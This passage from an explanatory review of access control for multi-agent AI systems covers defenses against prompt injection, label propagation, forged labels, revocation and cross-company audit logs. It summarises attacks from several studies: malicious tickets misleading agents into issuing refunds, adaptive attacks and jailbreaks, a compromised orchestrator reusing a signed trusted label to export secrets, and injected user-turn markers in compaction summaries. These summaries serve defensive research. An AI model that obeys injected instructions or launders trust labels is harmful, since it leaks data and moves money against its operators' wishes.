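| | No defense | SafeFlow |
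|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, average | 69.3% | 12.7% |
| Harmless tasks completed, by benchmark | 93.6–96.5% | 88.9–92.4% |
| False alarms, by benchmark | 0.8–2.2% | 4.6–7.2% |

The best of three rival defenses, which examined only prompts and pending actions, let 27.5 percent of attacks through. Two further results suggest that the benefit comes from following the path. SafeFlow blocked 68 of 86 harmful workflows in which each step looked acceptable on its own. When the researchers let only three of the seven labels pass between agents, the attack success rate rose from 12.7 to 22.8 percent.

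For a team that handles 1,000 refunds a day, false alarms at these rates would hold up about 46 to 72 legitimate ones. SafeFlow also added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow. Dai and colleagues don't give the delay for harmless work. A customer waiting for a refund wouldn't notice nine seconds, but the extra calls might noticeably raise a company's costs.

Attackers succeeded more often when they adapted. When they hid the evidence, split the work among more agents or disguised the tools and targets, 20.9 to 24.5 percent of attacks succeeded. The most effective of four standard jailbreaks, which reword a request to get past a model's refusals, raised the rate to 32.3 percent.

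The default labels don't cover payments. A version with 14 labels treats a payment as a risky action and requires a validated account, amount and authorization before releasing it. This version let through 8.9 percent of attacks and raised the average false alarm rate from 5.9 to 7.4 percent. The payments team could add a rule that holds any refund to an account changed earlier in the same workflow. Muruaga's forbidden pairs can express a similar rule, but they apply to one session's history, whereas SafeFlow's graph can include both B and D.

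The graph can show where a request came from only if both agents report to it. In the tests, every agent ran in one environment that recorded all messages and tool calls. Dai and colleagues list a missing connection as a known cause of failure, in which the graph contains two plausible events with no link between them. If the records team doesn't share D's log, the account change never enters the graph.

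### Losing the label in a summary

A label on a file stays with the file, but agents also pass on summaries and translations, in which software that looks for copied phrases may find none. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) identifies two harder cases. Untrusted text can change which tool an agent calls even if none of its words appear in the call, and an agent can save a note in one session and use it days later, after the labels from the first session are gone.

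Their system, NeuroTaint, looks for these connections in an agent's logs. It saves labels along with anything the agent stores. When the agent takes a sensitive action, NeuroTaint compares the action with earlier sources, first by exact wording and then by meaning. If nothing matches, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have acted the same way if the source had contained neutral text such as "No relevant information found."

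Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. They compared NeuroTaint with Fides, a 2025 system that labels data and restricts tool calls. NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms, while Fides missed 92 and raised 106. NeuroTaint's F1 score, which combines both kinds of error and is 1 for a perfect result, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for Fides.

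The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fides, which is designed to block risky paths and so treats any path from a source to an action as suspicious. Also, 40 of its 92 misses came from four agent frameworks in which it flagged nothing, which looks more like a problem with the setup than with paraphrase. Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses were cases in which repeated rewording had changed the text too much or the text had passed through memory. NeuroTaint takes about a quarter of a second per run and works only after the agent has finished, so it could help the payments team find out why B paid but wouldn't stop the payment.

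*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) makes a similar comparison before anything leaves the system. It first uses cautious labels to identify which protected records could have influenced an output. A separate model, outside the agent's reasoning, then checks whether the proposed output reveals any of those records, even in paraphrase or code. This method needs a list of protected records, so it suits the customer's fraud score better than a stranger's ticket.

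When a coding agent's conversation gets too long, the software replaces it with a summary. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) found that the summary format has no place to record a note's origin, so an instruction from a stranger's file looks the same as one from the user. In a survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) suggest linking each claim in a summary to its original evidence and recording which decisions that evidence may influence. In the refund example, "the duplicate charge is confirmed" would link back to the customer's ticket, and B's software could detect that no payment record supports it.

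### When everything ends up restricted

A running label can't get lost in a paraphrase, because it covers everything the agent has read. But it can only become stricter, a problem researchers call label creep. If B handles 50 requests in one session, the first ticket lowers its trust level to 0 and all 50 refunds fail.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how far the arrangement of agents can limit the spread of sensitivity labels. They used random tasks of up to 20 tool calls, some marked sensitive, and no language models. Any agent that received sensitive data kept the label from then on. They measured loss as the share of tool calls that were sensitive or ran after their agent had picked up the label.

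The loss was lowest when every agent could message every other agent directly. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, this arrangement added nothing to the best achievable loss for the task, while a ring added about 3 percentage points, a hierarchy about 4, and routing everything through a central orchestrator about 5. An agent in the middle picks up the label of everything it relays and passes it on to the next agent.

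So peers that write to each other directly have less label creep than children that communicate through a parent. But the direct connections also let every agent reach whatever the most privileged one can. Someone has to monitor those connections, and a full network of $n$ agents has $n(n-1)/2$ of them, which means 10 for five agents and 190 for 20. Adding agents reduced the number of lost calls, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few agents rather than many. Even the ideal arrangement lost many calls, though, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to lift labels.

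Another approach passes on only the labels of inputs that seem to have influenced the output. Siddiqui and colleagues developed a method for this, and Kravchenko and colleagues think it could work alongside APPA. But it depends on estimating influence correctly, and if the estimate overlooks the ticket, B's refund goes through.

APPA's remedy is to send a disposable child branch to read the untrusted text. The parent first sets the form of the answer, for example an order number and one of three complaint types, with no free text allowed. Reading the ticket lowers the child's trust level, and the child returns the completed form. The company can decide in advance to trust such forms, so that the parent's label doesn't change. That decision carries some risk, because a misled child can still fill in the form incorrectly, for example by choosing "duplicate charge" for a customer who paid once.

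Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on a public benchmark of agent attacks and on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 multistep office tasks. None of the attacks succeeded in 1,320 runs with APPA's protection, and the agents completed between 64.2 and 91 percent of their tasks, depending on the model and setting. They would have completed far fewer with the protection alone. With GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp, the agent completed 88 percent of tasks. That fell to 56.5 percent without child branches, and to 35 percent without the list of possible remedies that APPA returns with each refusal. APPA also did better than two versions of Fides on Bench-Corp, but the researchers configured both versions themselves and note that their Fides policies left out several of the rules that the tasks tested.

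### Peers that drop or forge labels

B's software has to get A's label from somewhere, and a label sent by A may be better than A deserves. An attacker might control A, or A's software might be carelessly written.

A missing label is the easier problem. APPA records unlabeled data as unknown. When an action depends on the missing information, APPA blocks the action unless an approved component can supply a label, and each component has a limit on how much trust it can assign. If B's software worked this way, A would gain nothing by removing a label.

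Forged labels are harder to handle, especially when labels are ordinary text in front of the message. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) tests labels of this kind for A2A messages against forgeries that copy their format. *Compaction Laundering* found that in some coding agents, a stranger's file can include a line break followed by the marker for a user's turn. Once the software has turned the conversation into plain text, that line is indistinguishable from something the user typed. Labels therefore belong in a separate field that the model can't write to.

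Signing that field isn't enough. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) tested an orchestrator controlled by an attacker that held a genuine, signed "trusted" label from an earlier harmless call. The orchestrator attached that label to a request to export secrets and left out the untrusted text that had prompted the request. A check that relied on the label the agent supplied allowed the export. The check blocked it when it used a record of everything the agent had read, kept by software outside the agent. For Paul and Nandy's signed messages, A's software would likewise have to write the record of origin and prevent A's model from editing it.

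For this reason, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the labels, and the software that spreads and checks them, among the parts of a system that everyone has to trust. When A and B are peers, B's team has to trust software that A's team runs. If B's team doesn't trust it, B can treat everything from A as level 0, which is safe but brings back the problem of getting an honest refund approved.

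### Who may lift a restriction?

Zhou and Zhang distinguish two ways to relax a label. Endorsement lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, and declassification lets restricted data go to someone new. In the worked example, B needs an endorsement to issue the refund and a declassification to email the customer.

The email is the simpler of the two. APPA lets a company register code that removes sensitive content and gives the result a new label. Here the code could put the amount into a fixed sentence and leave out the fraud score.

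An outside authority can approve one exact call for the refund. In a similar example from Kravchenko and colleagues, a support agent tries to refund a customer, APPA reports that a manager must approve, and the agent gets an approval that works once. The approval doesn't raise B's trust level, so the next refund in the same session needs a new approval. B also can't change the order number afterwards, because the approval covers only the call the manager saw. The authority can be a person, a set of rules or another model, and each has a mandate that limits what it may approve. A model could be fooled, but only into approving something within its mandate.

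A source can be reliable without having the right to decide. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may send a report to one partner contact. A company directory can supply the contact's name, Alice, but an instruction in a document to copy in Bob can't add him as a recipient. Limiting the source's answer to "yes" or "no" doesn't solve this. If an agent asks a source whether a draft is approved for release, a "yes" can still send confidential data out of the company, so the software must check that the source has the right to approve. B can use payment records to establish that the company charged a card twice, but not to decide that customers with broken parcels get their money back.

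The approval must also keep its limits when it is passed to the system that acts on it. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the software turns this into a credential for sending any mail. The mail server checks the credential correctly but would still deliver the summary to Bob. If the payments team's software similarly turned the approval for order 7731 into a general refund permission, B would regain the access it had before the label check stopped it.

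The payments team can register the code behind refund_duplicate_charge as the authority for refunding duplicate charges. This makes that narrow operation an exception to a rule that otherwise blocks every refund prompted by a ticket. If a parcel arrived broken, someone on the payments team would still have to approve that individual refund.

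## What happens when a handoff crosses company lines or permission is withdrawn midway?

In the refund example, A and B belong to different teams at the same company. If the payments team doubts a request, it can find out who runs A, ask a manager or read the support team's logs. This is possible because the company's systems form a trust domain, a set of systems in which one authority governs identities and permissions. When an agent hands work to another company's agent, the work leaves that domain. Withdrawing a permission partway through a task causes a related problem even within one company, because the agent holding the work may not receive notice in time.

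### What a shared authority provides

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) proposes a system for US federal agencies in which a single service issues every delegation token. Agents can't sign tokens themselves, so the service can refuse any delegation that widens the scope. Each token contains a hash of the one before it, and the service keeps them all, so an investigator can trace any action back to the person who began the task.

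| | Within one trust domain | Between two companies |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The receiver looks the sender up in a common directory | The receiver has to decide whether to believe the other company's statement about its agent |
| Policy | One authority decides who may request what | Each company has its own rules and can't change the other's |
| Withdrawal | The authority cancels a permission in one place | The other company has to receive the news or ask for it |
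| Logs | An investigator can search all of them | Each company has its own and may not share them |

Patil's design can cover several organizations only if they all accept the same service. When a task enters another agency, the service keeps the original rules and adds that agency's own. Federal agencies could plausibly agree on such a service, but a customer and every business their personal assistant deals with probably couldn't.

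More often, a company receives authority that another company's systems issued, and the two have no agreement about it. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an internet draft, treats this as the general case. Valid signatures can show that the authority narrowed at each step, but the receiving company still has to decide whether to trust the first signer.

Consumers' agents pose an even harder problem, because businesses have little or no control over the agents' identities. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes this point. If a customer gives an agent her password, the business may not be able to tell the agent from the customer.

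### A correct refusal that loses the deposit

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes what can happen to the user when such a handoff fails. A user asks a personal assistant agent to secure a rental apartment. The assistant may pay a holding deposit up to a set limit and send only the documents the application requires. The letting agency keeps the deposit if the user doesn't complete the application.

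The assistant pays the deposit, which takes the apartment off the market, and then hands the job of collecting documents to the agency's intake agent. Because of an outdated permission or a malicious prompt, that agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A monitor outside the model detects the violation and stops the workflow. The user's data is safe, but the deposit is gone, the application is incomplete and the user has only a generic error message.

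A person might lose the deposit in the same way, but Bhatia and Neuman argue that a person could negotiate, complain to someone more senior or decide that the apartment is worth the loss of privacy. The monitor stops without offering the user that choice.

A more careful assistant would have asked for a list of required documents before it paid. This would help if the agency's agent always asked for too much, but not if a malicious prompt changed its demands after the payment. The paper is an argument built on this example and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often users lose money this way.

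### Why a trust score shouldn't cross the boundary alone

Some proposed systems estimate how well an action matches what the user wanted and let it proceed if the estimate is high enough. Bhatia and Neuman distinguish this estimate from a check of the rules. Software can establish that a deposit is within its limit, but nobody can fully confirm what the user had in mind, even afterwards. They therefore want systems to report a pass or fail for the rules and a separate score, marked as uncertain, for how well the action matches the user's intent.

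Suppose the assistant sends the agency's agent a score of 0.9 along with its request. The score depended on the user's conversation and on how the assistant weighed it, neither of which the agency has. The agency's agent can accept the score without checking it or try to make its own estimate, usually without the user's original words. The assistant could also send the evidence, but that would reveal private conversations to another company.

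Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a bare score is worse than no score if the receiver trusts it naively, because a missing score at least makes it clear that the receiver has to judge for itself. They propose sending either a cryptographic summary of the evidence or nothing, but they don't know whether such a summary is possible. They also conjecture that companies may be unable, even in principle, to transfer this kind of trust without transferring the underlying data.

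Companies sometimes trust numbers from other companies. A lender can use a credit score without seeing a borrower's full history, because lenders can compare past scores with who repaid. A score for intent is harder to check because there is no equally clear outcome to compare it with. Users' later complaints provide some evidence, but a user who accepts a result may only be tolerating it.

### A remedy attached to the permission

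Software engineers have for decades used the saga pattern for processes that may fail halfway. They pair each step with a compensating action, such as canceling a reservation, which runs if a later step fails. Recent agent systems already put these actions in the workflow plan. Bhatia and Neuman argue that this isn't enough, because the letting agency's agent never receives the plan. They want the token to carry the compensating action too, since the token crosses the company boundary.

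A token that lets an agent reserve EUR 500 on a card could also carry the authority to release the reservation. The issuer would choose this way of undoing the action when creating the token, so that whichever agent encounters a failure doesn't have to work out its own. Nobody has tested this proposal yet. A service can check some tokens offline, but it then receives no signal that another branch of the task has failed and that it should release the reservation. The companies would also need to agree on who is legally responsible for releasing it.

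Retrying a failed step isn't safe by itself. Bhatia and Neuman cite work on ACRFence, a defense against attacks that exploit restoring an agent to an earlier state. That work showed that a restored agent may write a slightly different request the second time. A payment system could treat that as a new refund and pay twice. Zhou and Zhang recommend giving each operation an identifier so that a service that supports duplicate detection can recognize the repeated request. The agent's software should create that identifier, because a model might write a new one on the retry.

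Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge that none of this would return the deposit in the apartment example. When a step can't be undone, they want the system to ask the user before it stops, with a short summary of what has finished, what is pending and what the user stands to lose. The user could then refuse the demand and accept the loss, or hand over the documents. Bhatia and Neuman leave open who should decide if the user is asleep.

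Bhatia and Neuman also worry that good recovery could make the earlier checks worse. Developers want to interrupt users less often, so if mistakes are easy to undo, they may let agents act on weaker estimates of what the user wants, while someone else bears the consequences of the failed attempts. Economists call this moral hazard. Bhatia and Neuman present it as a hypothesis that nobody has measured in agent systems, and note that researchers still debate whether seat belts similarly lead people to drive less carefully.

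To counter this, each rollback would permanently lower an agent's reputation score, even if no damage remained. It isn't clear which agent should take the penalty, because the paper says in one place that it falls on the agent that initiated the failure and in another that it falls on the upstream agent. In the apartment example, the agency's agent initiated the failure, and the upstream agent is the user's assistant, which did nothing wrong. If other companies relied on the reputation score, it would need evidence behind it, for the same reason a score for intent would.

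### When permission ends before the refund

Suppose the payments team now requires a chain of signed grants for every new refund. Maria approves a refund, but changes her mind while B is working on it.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Maria's approval system gives A a grant for order 7731, valid until 10:15 |
| 10:02 | A passes the grant to B, and B accepts the task |
| 10:04 | A monitor reports that a malicious ticket has misled A, and Maria withdraws A's authority |
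| 10:06 | B asks the payment system to issue the refund |
| 10:15 | The grant expires |

If the payment system checks only the expiry time, it pays, because the grant has nine minutes left. A three-minute grant would have prevented the payment, but it would also stop a legitimate refund whenever B was slow. Surapani and colleagues describe both failures. A token can outlast its task, or it can expire mid-task and force a new approval without the original reason for it. People who are asked to renew approvals too often start granting broad ones that the system stores.

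Speed makes expiry times less useful for agents than for people. An agent that makes two calls a second could make 600 after a withdrawal if its token had five minutes left. Tallam, in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, cites an analysis by Parakhin (2026) that recommends counting calls instead. With agent speed $v$, token lifetime $TTL$ and a recheck after every $n$ calls, the number of unauthorized calls grows as

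$$O(v \cdot TTL)$$

with an expiry time, but is at most $n$ with a count. In Parakhin's comparison, counting reduced unauthorized operations by a factor of 120. For refunds, however, one unauthorized call is already too many, so the payment system should check every time.

A fresh check at 10:06 stops the refund if it covers the permission Maria withdrew. If the payment system checks the grant with Maria's system, it detects the withdrawal and rejects the refund. If it checks only whether B may issue refunds, the check still passes, because nobody withdrew B's own permission. Even with no attacker involved, Maria could reasonably believe she had stopped the refund when she had stopped only A.

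The fresh check also stops refunds whenever the payment system can't reach Maria's system, and across companies it requires the other company to respond. Patil varies the frequency of checks by risk. The most sensitive tools require a check at every call, medium-risk agents check for withdrawals at regular intervals, and auditors review low-risk actions afterwards. A medium-risk agent can therefore keep acting for up to one interval after permission is withdrawn.

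### When should the system check?

Maria's change of mind is one example of what Tallam calls temporal validity, the problem of keeping authorization correct while a workflow runs. A person may change jobs, or a company may reclassify a document, while agents are still using the old permissions. Tallam compares three times at which a system could check:

- A check at the start is simple, but misses everything that changes later.
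- A check at each access catches changes, but can stop a task halfway and leave the earlier steps to undo.
- A check before delivering the result prevents the wrong person from seeing it, but the agents may have done all the work for nothing.

The last option works better for a report than for a refund, since B would already have paid the refund. Tallam considers the choice a governance decision that each organization should make explicitly, but favors checking permission at each access.

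These failures don't require an attacker. On a production platform for companies, Tallam observed that a gateway meant to limit each session to one shared workspace sometimes failed to connect the session to its workspace. When that happened, it silently allowed wider access instead of refusing. In a related bug, the platform reported that a user had entered a workspace even though the step that set the user's permissions had failed. Engineers fixed both bugs. These are preliminary observations from one platform, but they show how an ordinary error can change what a session may do after the initial check.

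Bhatia and Neuman are only partly fair when they criticize models like Tallam's for leaving the user with nothing after a refusal. Tallam says a system should be able to return the results it was allowed to obtain, without presenting them as complete, and should trace any results that depended on unauthorized access. This helps an analyst waiting for a report more than a tenant who has paid a deposit.

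### Passing security events up and down the chain

*Agent-ZTA* addresses the two minutes between the monitor's warning and B's refund request. It is for cases in which every credential is still valid but the condition of some agent in the chain has changed. It separates what the chain originally allowed agent $i$ to do, $D_i$, from what the agent may do at time $t$, $E_i(t)$, and requires that

$$E_i(t) \subseteq D_i.$$

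When an outside monitor reports that an agent is degraded or compromised, software outside the model decides which other agents and actions the report affects. A warning about A can restrict B's work on A's task, so the payment system would reject the refund at 10:06 even if Maria had not yet withdrawn anything. If the warning is about B, for example because B read a malicious document, the system reassesses A's work on the same task but leaves A's other tasks alone. In the strictest mode, called jail, the affected branch keeps only a few harmless permissions.

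*Agent-ZTA* uses worked cases as its tests and reports no experiments. In these cases, A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and C may read and write one resource. Under the example policy, A's condition affects C's permission to write but not its permission to read.

| Situation | Result for C |
|---|---|
| Every agent is normal | May read and write |
| A is degraded | May read but not write |
| A's security record is missing or too old | May not write |
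| C has taken in untrusted input, and its branch is in jail mode | May not write on this branch |
| An agent outside the chain is degraded | No new restriction |
| Writing was never in C's original scope | May not write, whatever the agents' condition |

The results follow from the rules, so they show that the design is consistent, but not how many attacks it would stop or how much it would slow agents down. The paper calls for a comparison with a system that checks only the calling agent. Agent-ZTA doesn't detect compromised agents itself, cancel calls already in progress or reverse completed ones.

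Agents outside the permission chain matter most in handoffs between peers. If B pays with its own standing permission, A isn't in the chain behind the payment, so a warning about A doesn't affect it. Between companies, the letting agency would also have to report that its own agent had been compromised, and it might be slow to do so. Refusing whenever a report is missing would be safe, but it would block most work with companies that don't send reports.

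### Withdrawing one delegation without stopping everyone

Maria may want to withdraw the refund authority she delegated to A without shutting B down, since other agents rely on B. *VERA* (2026) proposes a rule for this. Let $G$ be the network of delegations, $e$ the one that Maria withdraws, and $\operatorname{reach}(G)$ the agents that still have some path of delegations from a source of authority. The agents that should lose their authority are

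$$\operatorname{reach}(G) \setminus \operatorname{reach}(G \setminus \{e\}).$$

Suppose Maria authorizes agent A to issue refunds, and A passes that authority to agent B and to a bank's agent. A and the bank's agent have no other source of refund authority, but B also has a delegation from a returns agent that someone else authorized. If Maria withdraws her delegation, A and the bank's agent lose their refund authority, while B keeps the authority it got from the returns agent. Canceling refund authority for every agent below A would wrongly stop B, and canceling it only within Maria's company would miss the bank's agent. The payment system also needs to check which delegation each request relies on, because B shouldn't be able to finish A's refund using the returns agent's delegation.

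The effect of a withdrawal also depends on how far the task has gone. Zhou and Zhang explain that it can block future reads, but information an agent has already stored needs separate limits on its use, and nobody can recall information that has reached its recipient. If the assistant had already sent the user's bank history to the letting agency, withdrawing its permission would not get the history back. Maria, however, may still be able to cancel a refund that the bank hasn't processed.

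### Three accurate logs and no answer

Suppose the payments team wants to know which agent caused a bad refund. A and the returns agent had both written to B about the same order.

| Log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Support team | 10:02:10: A asked B to refund EUR 400 on order 7731 |
| Returns team | 10:02:40: the returns agent asked B to refund EUR 400 on order 7731 |
| Payments team | 10:06:00: B refunded EUR 400 on order 7731 |

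Every log entry is correct, but together they don't show which message B was acting on, even with timestamps, because B could have taken the requests in either order. If a contractor runs the returns agent, the payments team may never see the second log and may wrongly blame A. Shared credentials make this worse, because an agent that uses a person's login appears in the log as that person.

Patil gives an example with four organizations. One agency's intake agent asks a contractor's agent for medical records, the contractor's agent calls a cloud provider's database, and another agency's agent recommends denying benefits because of a misread laboratory value. To explain the denial, investigators need to know who authorized access to the records and at which step the error arose, but no single organization's log covers both.

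The refund log would be much more useful if it included identifiers that the other logs also contained:

```
workflow:  ticket-5512
grant:     maria-0091
request:   message-A-204
agent:     agent-B, copy 3
action:    refund-8830
```

The request identifier matches A's message and not the returns agent's, which settles the immediate question. The workflow identifier connects every step that began with the same ticket, and the grant identifier shows whose authority B used. The copy number matters because a company may run many copies of one agent. Flanagan (2026) notes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that standards have often blurred the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it.

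B's software has to copy the workflow, grant and request identifiers from A's message into its own records, and the companies need a common format for them. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a May draft, proposes shared audit records that would connect a user's intent to the final action, including changes in the delegation chain. Tallam adds that a reviewer should be able to judge the record without rerunning the task or checking current permissions, since these may have changed.

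Even joined logs have gaps. If B's model had read both messages before it acted, the request identifier would show which message the software was processing, but not whether the other had influenced the model. Hashes like Patil's reveal changes to recorded steps, but not steps that a company never recorded.

Identifiers that cross company lines also threaten privacy. Flanagan worries that services could use them to link one person's activities. An agent's requests may reveal more than ordinary browsing does. For example, a flight request could reveal that someone has a medical condition and is hiding a job interview from their employer. Giving each task a new identifier that doesn't name the person would reduce this risk while still letting an investigator follow that task.

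Standards for these records are at an early stage. In May 2026, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* asked the IETF to hold an exploratory session on auditing agents across organizations. The IETF declined the request on July 6, but Flanagan reports that an AUDIT session took place at the later IETF meeting in San Francisco.

### Where NIST's work stands

NIST began its project on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026). The paper consists mostly of questions, including whether to tie an agent's identity to an organization's boundaries, how to enforce that, and how to issue and revoke agents' keys. NIST took comments until April 2. In the description of a November 10 talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) counts more than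 600 formal responses and still calls the demonstration project "planned".

The August blog post, which drew on those comments, recommends giving each agent its own identity and short-lived, narrow credentials, and warns against relying too heavily on human approval. For chains of agents, it points to Transaction Tokens, an emerging specification for passing authorization details from one call to the next so that authority narrows along the way. The series continued in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

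On September 15, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), they tell federal agencies and cloud providers how to issue, check and revoke tokens securely, including when one organization accepts another's sign-ins. They could help Maria's withdrawal reach the payment system, but they concern tokens in general and don't establish whether B may act at A's request.

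NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI"), lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". NIST has released a summary of the responses and an online resource hub, and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. It has not decided the project's scope or whether to build a demonstration. For now, companies whose agents hand work to each other have to cover identities, withdrawal of permission and access to logs in their own agreements.
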